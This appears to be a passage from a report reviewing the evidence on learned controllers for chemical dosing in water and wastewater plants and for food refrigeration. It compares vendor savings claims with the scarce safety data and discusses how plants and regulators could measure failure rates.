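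- US food rules require validation when a change to a control measure could affect whether it works. However, warehouses that store only packaged food are exempt from that requirement. If the food needs refrigeration for safety, they have to control and monitor its temperature, correct any problems and check their records and instruments, but they do not have to validate the controls.
- The World Health Organization advises water suppliers to review their plans regularly and after significant changes, and to validate new or altered control measures. The EU requires suppliers to review their risk assessments at least every six years, which is far too seldom to keep up with a controller that changes every month.

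In all four cases, somebody at the plant has to decide that the change matters. They are likely to do so when a contractor installs a new compressor, because everyone can see it. But a software update may arrive from the supplier overnight, and the person responsible for the food-safety plan may never hear of it.

A plant can close this gap by writing the controller into the plan. The plan could name the approved version, the range of setpoints it may use and how long each corrective action takes. Retraining within that range would require only the supplier's usual tests. A wider range, a new sensor input or a different objective would require a review before the plant uses the new version. If moving the food takes three hours and the room can warm by 1 °C an hour, the plan would forbid any setpoint above 5 °C, whichever algorithm chooses it.

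## What the record from real plants shows

Learned controllers help run dozens of water treatment plants, most of them in South Korea. Plant owners and software suppliers have published much more about what the software saves than about how often it gave a bad command or an operator had to step in, so the record is better evidence about cost than about safety.

### Ranking the evidence

Simulation is the weakest evidence, because it tests the controller only on problems that somebody put into the model. A replica plant, a small copy of the real process, adds real water and real sensors, but the tests are usually short and don't supply drinking water. When a controller advises operators on a working plant, they can judge whether its advice makes sense, but they also keep the worst advice from reaching the equipment, so the trial doesn't show what that advice would have done.

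In a closed-loop trial, the commands go straight to the pumps or compressors. Such a trial is most useful if the old and new controllers alternate, as in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, so that both operate under similar weather and demand.

Only long routine use can reveal rare failures. A company that has used a learned controller for four years, as ENEOS has, can count the failures in that time, but without a comparison it can't tell whether the previous method would have had fewer.

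Most of the figures below come from a company that sells the controller or an owner that has invested in it, so they may be biased.

### Korean plants in routine use

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has the most extensive record. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, describes AI control at 43 plants. The software covers eight processes, from intake to ozone dosing.

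To set the coagulant dose, the software first sorts the raw water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, turbidity and electrical conductivity. It then predicts a dose with a model chosen for that kind of water, with separate models for normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain and algae. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data, and the software recalculates every one to five minutes. Operators who relied on laboratory tests took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change.

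Separate models for storms should help with the seasonal imbalance in the data, because the many days of clear water can't outweigh the few muddy ones. But each storm model then has only those few days to learn from. The plant can also use the wrong model if the sorting step misclassifies the water, for example when a dirty turbidity meter makes storm water look normal.

K-water's first trial of learned dosing, in 2019 and 2020, cut chemical use by 4% at the Hwaseong plant. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports a 14% reduction at the same plant, which has operated with the full system since 2022. Neither source states the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better software.

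Most of the savings come from parts of the system other than chemicals and disinfection. Shin puts the total at about $6.8 million a year, of which chemicals and disinfection account for $1.94 million, or roughly $45,000 per plant, and cheaper inspections account for $3.15 million. Shin reports the total as savings already achieved, but Blue Dot Network gives almost the same amount, 9.5 billion won, as a projection for all 43 plants.

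Installed software does not always control the plant. At Hwaseong, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government reports, people are only minimally involved in setting the chemical doses. But MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* reports that across K-water's plants, 44 by its count, operators have had trouble understanding the reasons for the AI's recommendations, which has limited their trust in it and their use of it. MakinaRocks is supplying software to explain the recommendations, so it has an interest in describing the problem. Still, if staff at some plants often set the dose themselves, the years since installation overstate how long the learned models have been in control.

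Shin describes the result as "zero human error" but does not report how many turbidity breaches, operator overrides or switches to a fallback occurred before or after the change.

Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports on a second formally tested Korean system, a controller from the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT). Seven models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and the software tries each dose in a virtual copy of the plant before using it in the real one. Over 12 weeks, the plant used 6.88% less chemical than with previous methods, and a Korean certification body issued a performance certificate.

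The outside check makes this stronger evidence than a supplier's own figure, but 12 weeks cannot cover all four seasons. The water measured 1 NTU or less, but the article does not say where in the plant the institute measured it. That reading would be good for water leaving a settling tank but poor for filtered water, for which the US limit is 0.3 NTU.

More such evidence should follow. The city of Daejeon scheduled an AI coagulant system at its Wolpyeong plant to begin full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

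### Drayton Valley after the pilot

The earlier Drayton Valley experiments used a pilot system whose water went to the sewer, as Amii's *ISL Adapt* confirms. RL Core Technologies (RLCore) has since deployed a reinforcement-learning agent at the treatment plant itself. The agent adjusts the coagulant setpoint within limits that the operators manage.

RL Core Technologies, the vendor, reports in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that chemical costs fell by 13% compared with operator dosing in 2025. It also reports that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one, which it calls a 95% improvement, although the reduction is 92%. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* repeats the 13% figure and also reports a 15% cut in the water used for backwashing. It describes the project as a pilot whose results indicate that such gains "are possible",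 which is more cautious than the vendor's wording.

RL Core does not state how long the comparison lasted or whether the river was equally muddy in both periods. A year with a mild spring thaw needs less coagulant under either control method. Alternating the methods daily worked for cooling plants but would not fully solve this problem, because membrane clogging can take days to appear. The plant would need to alternate in blocks of several weeks and include at least one thaw under each method.

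The faster response may matter more for safety than the chemical savings. If a storm muddies the river, an agent that responds within an hour instead of 12 shortens the underdosing by 11 hours. But the agent would respond just as quickly to a false turbidity reading, which an operator might have questioned first.

The plant also uses ultrafiltration membranes, whose pores are far smaller than *Cryptosporidium*. An intact membrane blocks the parasite even when the coagulant dose is wrong, so a dosing error mainly clogs the membrane. At a conventional plant with sand filters, the same error could let the parasite through. A good record at Drayton Valley is therefore weak evidence that the agent would be safe at a conventional plant.

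A second agent at Drayton Valley controls how hard and how long the plant flushes its membranes. RL Core Technologies' *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that the membranes' permeability, meaning how easily water passes through them, rose by 25% in ten months, although they were nearing or past their rated life of ten years. If both agents ran at the same time, cleaner membranes may have contributed to the chemical savings. Higher permeability can also mean damage, because water passes easily through a torn membrane. The plant's early-morning membrane tests could show whether the membranes stayed intact, and those results, if published, would be better evidence about safety than the 25% rise.

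### The odour scrubber and RLTune

RL Core's other main case is a scrubber that uses chemicals to wash hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas released by wastewater, out of the air. The agent adjusts the scrubber's acidity, its water flow and how strongly the liquid oxidises the gas.

*How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually*, a summary by the vendor RL Core Technologies, reports a saving of roughly 25% compared with manual procedures, with gas removal staying above 90%. On its home page, the company claims a 47% cut in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR, a Canadian utility, in less than 12 months. If both figures describe the same scrubber, the vendor has not explained the difference. They may cover different periods, or one may measure the amount of chemical and the other its cost.

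Safety is easier to assure for a scrubber than for coagulation, because an instrument can measure the gas that gets through a scrubber, but no comparable instrument measures parasites in filtered water.

RL Core launched its product RLTune in June 2026 with a press release that claims improvements of 15–25% in chemical and energy use at working plants. The 13% saving at Drayton Valley and the 47% saving at EPCOR both fall outside that range, so a prospective buyer should ask which plants it covers. The release also quotes Drayton Valley's head of infrastructure, who reports "fewer surprises in the control room". This is the closest the vendor comes to reporting a safety result, and it would be much more useful with a count of those surprises before and after the controller was installed.

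According to the same release, RLTune needs no simulator and keeps learning on the working plant, within limits set by the operators, who can override it at any time. Its record therefore covers a series of different versions of the controller, not just the one now in use.

RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, told WaterWorld that the operator stays in control because the world is not ready for a fully autonomous algorithm. Rao gave the example of a football match, which changes water use in ways the operator can foresee but the agent cannot. Rao also mentioned a new customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month. The expected saving of 15–20% came from a simulation, and Rao said that even 5% would be welcome.

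### Software that advises operators

Some plants use learned models only to suggest a dose. At Tokyo's Misono plant, which can treat 300,000 m³ a day, a neural network predicts the coagulant dose up to two hours ahead from 12 inputs, such as turbidity and alkalinity. It also shows the operator past doses under similar conditions. The Japan Water Research Center says the system is meant to help less experienced staff, because dosing knowledge is hard to put in a manual.

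With 27 months of training data, the predictions differed from the actual doses by an average of 10.7% over a year, less than with 12 months of data. At a dose of 40 mg/l, a difference of 10.7% is about 4 mg/l. If each mg/l changed the settled turbidity by 0.05 NTU, as in the earlier example, the water would be about 0.2 NTU cloudier or clearer. An error of that size is tolerable with an operator checking, but errors during storms can be much larger than the yearly average.

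A system at the Görväln plant in Sweden also imitates its operators. *Quicker response to quality changes in incoming water with decision support* describes a statistical model that calculates the coagulant dose they would usually choose from five properties of the raw water, including its colour and conductivity. The developers checked it against two years of past data and intended it as a step from manual to automatic dosing.

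Imitating operators has a safety advantage that a comparison of savings would not show. If operators keep the water clearer than the law requires, a model that copies them keeps that margin too, whereas a cost-minimising agent can save money by reducing it. But the model also copies the operators' mistakes, and it has little to copy in conditions they never faced.

In *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection*, Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues (2024) developed a system that recommends coagulant and disinfectant doses. They validated it on a replica of a drinking-water plant, where a team can try doses that would be too risky at a working plant, and then gave it to a real plant for staff feedback. Such feedback can reveal recommendations that are confusing or plainly wrong, but it cannot establish what the water quality would be if nobody checked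 them.

### Large savings in wastewater

Wastewater plants report some of the largest savings. *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing* (Show, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proprietary AI system that adjusts a full-scale municipal plant. Compared with manual operation, the system cut the use of one coagulant by over 34% and another by over 66%, and the treated water met the discharge rules. The reported removal rates, such as "up to" 99% of suspended solids, are best results, so they are little help in judging safety, which depends on the plant's worst days.

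Savings of this size suggest that the operators had been adding far more coagulant than the plant needed on most days. Some of the excess may have been wasted and some may have protected against sudden changes in the sewage, but a chemical bill does not distinguish between the two.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) illustrates how a simulation can make low doses look safe. The researchers trained a neural network to act as a virtual plant, using 227 records, about one a day, from a plant in northern China. They then trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms in the virtual plant to dose a coagulant and a polymer. All three scored better than proportional control, a common method that raises the dose in proportion to the incoming load.

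In a further test, the researchers raised the pollution in the incoming water by up to 50% and compared one of the learned agents with proportional control:

| Incoming pollution | Learned agent: chemical cost | Learned agent: cases within limits | Proportional control: chemical cost | Proportional control: cases within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.66 | 100% | 8.68 | – |
| 30% higher | 1.60 | 88% | 11.27 | 80% |
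| 50% higher | 1.38 | 84% | 12.92 | 78% |

The agent spent less on chemicals as the water got dirtier. The paper attributes this to skill, arguing that heavy dosing becomes counterproductive at high loads, and calls the result critical safety evidence. A simpler explanation may be that the virtual plant used for training failed to capture how much the chemicals help, so buying them would have brought little benefit in training. On held-out records, the virtual plant explained only about a third of the variation in the treated water (an average $R^2$ of 0.34).

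The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers trained and evaluated the agent on the same virtual plant. The agent's lead over proportional control, 84% to 78%, is also small. If the researchers used 50 scenarios, as in their main comparison, that is a difference of three. They warn that the agent may underestimate the risks of low doses if the records lack the extreme conditions in which low doses cause trouble, and they call for tests on a pilot plant first.

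### Refrigeration

The most prominent industrial case in food refrigeration appears to involve no learning. Actemium, an engineering company, built an optimiser called RtCOP for a large producer of frozen French fries. In a press release, Rockwell Automation (2026), whose control system runs the software, reports an efficiency gain of 17% and estimated savings of $130,000 a year per site.

As Rockwell Automation's *Actemium Optimizes Industrial Refrigeration with AI* describes it, RtCOP is an optimising controller and not a learned one, although Rockwell calls it an AI application. The software calculates the coefficient of performance (COP), the heat removed per unit of electricity, for every possible combination of compressors, condensers and evaporators, then switches to the best one and repeats the process. Ten machines that can each be on or off have only 1,024 combinations, so a computer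 can check them all. Actemium wrote the program in conventional industrial programming languages, and Rockwell mentions no model fitted to data.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. The case study gives a 20% increase in COP, and a plant that removes the same heat with a COP 20% higher needs

$$1-\frac{1}{1.2}\approx 16.7\%$$

less electricity. These are the companies' early results from the first installation, and neither document gives the length of the measurement or the period used as a baseline.

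The baseline matters because COP also changes for reasons unrelated to the software. It rises in cool weather and when the evaporator runs warmer, which may mean warmer food. Nothing in Rockwell's account suggests that RtCOP saved energy by running the evaporator warmer, but the account includes no food temperatures that would rule this out.

Hao-Ran Li and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and a motor manufacturer, ran a smaller experiment that did use learning. Their controller for household refrigerators predicts when people will open the door. IIR's *Reinventing domestic refrigeration* reports that it used up to 28.7% less energy over one week than conventional control, while the cabinet temperature stayed stable. A cold store could use the same idea to prepare for deliveries. But a week is a short test, 28.7% was the best result, and the cabinet's temperature is only an indirect measure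 of the food's.

*A Study on Cyclical Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated a single storage cabinet for an hour, although it describes the work as control of a refrigerated warehouse. The best controller used 18.2% less electricity than the same learning algorithm with a fixed learning rate. This result does not show that a learned controller would use less electricity than an ordinary thermostat.

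The temperature results are not reassuring either. The controller missed its 5 °C target by an average of 3.17 °C, although part of this must come from the start of the run, when the surroundings were at 20 °C. The electricity figures look wrong. The baseline used 727 kWh. If that was within the simulated hour, the cabinet drew 727 kW on average, hundreds of times what such a cabinet needs. An error in the units would not change the percentage saved, but it would make the simulation harder to trust.

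A convincing field trial would need temperature probes inside packs of food, especially in the warmest parts of the room. The old and new controllers could alternate every week through a summer. The owner would then publish the highest food temperature, the longest time above the limit and the electricity used under each controller.

### What the trials measured

The tests of automatic control differ a good deal in what they compared and in whether they published any result related to safety:

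| Controller | Evidence | Measured by | Compared with | Published safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-water's plants | Routine use, at Hwaseong since 2022 | Owner | Not stated | None |
| KICT's coagulant controller | Plant trial, 12 weeks | Institute, with outside certification | Previous methods | Turbidity of 1 NTU or less |
| Drayton Valley's dosing agent | Working plant, length not stated | Vendor | Operator dosing in 2025 | None |
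| RtCOP (no learning described) | Working plant, length not stated | Companies involved | Not stated | None |
| Household refrigerator | Experiment, one week | Researchers | Conventional control | Stable cabinet temperature |
| Wastewater dosing agents | Simulation | Researchers | Proportional and random dosing | 84% of cases within limits at the highest load |
| Storage cabinet | Simulation, one hour | Researchers | Same algorithm, fixed learning rate | Average error of 3.17 °C |

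In these accounts, K-water, RL Core and Rockwell do not say how often operators overrode the controller or how often the plant switched to a fallback. Such counts would reveal problems long before anyone was harmed. If operators at a plant catch nine out of ten dangerous doses and corrected 20 in a year, about two more got past them, even if no customer fell ill. If it reported only incidents, that plant would publish the same safety record as one with no incidents and no overrides, which is in a much better position.

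### Why an absence of reported harm proves little

None of the suppliers and owners above reports that a learned controller harmed anyone. They have little reason to publicise a failure, and an outside investigator might not recognise one. An investigator may attribute a chlorine overdose to a faulty signal or a pump in the wrong mode without recording whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model chose the setpoint. Illness from a brief drop in filtration may never be traced to the water.

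Even a complete absence of harm would set only a loose limit on the risk. Suppose that 43 plants each ran a learned controller for one year without a harmful event. By the same arithmetic as for plant trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

$$\frac{3}{43}\approx 0.07\ \text{per plant per year}$$

or one event in about 14 years at each plant. If only one harmful event in four became public, a year without public reports would leave room for four times that rate, or one event in 3.6 years. If the learned models were also in charge only half of the time, the limit would be one event in 1.8 years of actual learned control.

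These limits are the highest rates consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. Regulators could narrow this gap by asking on their incident forms what determined the setpoint and which software version was running.

### A fair comparison with conventional control

Conventional control also fails, as it did in the overdoses at Glassford and Camino Real, so it would be unfair to reject learned control for being imperfect. But a list of investigations does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the plants that ran without trouble. National totals of broken limits are also hard to use, because they mix dosing errors with burst pipes, worn filters and missed samples.

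A plant's own history is a better baseline. US rules require a turbidity reading every 15 minutes, which gives 35,040 readings per filter per year. An owner could compare the years before and after the change, matching periods with similar raw water. Counting episodes of high turbidity would be better than counting readings, because a single ten-hour filter failure produces 40 high readings and could dominate the total.

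One plant's history is too short to show whether a learned controller is safe from serious failures. Suppose that conventional dosing caused one serious event in every 20 years of operation at a plant. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned controller does no worse would take about 60 years of operation without an event. A group of 43 plants could accumulate those 60 years in about 17 months, so K-water's records could be the most valuable in the field. The records would have to cover the summer rains and every plant, including those where staff switched the software off. Plants that share a design can also fail together, so 43 plants facing the same storm provide less evidence than 43 independent plants would.

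Cold stores need a similar baseline that separates control errors from other causes. Compressors break and people leave doors open under any controller, but the controller can affect how long the food stays cold afterwards. The owner should therefore compare both the number of temperature excursions and how much time staff had to respond to each breakdown.
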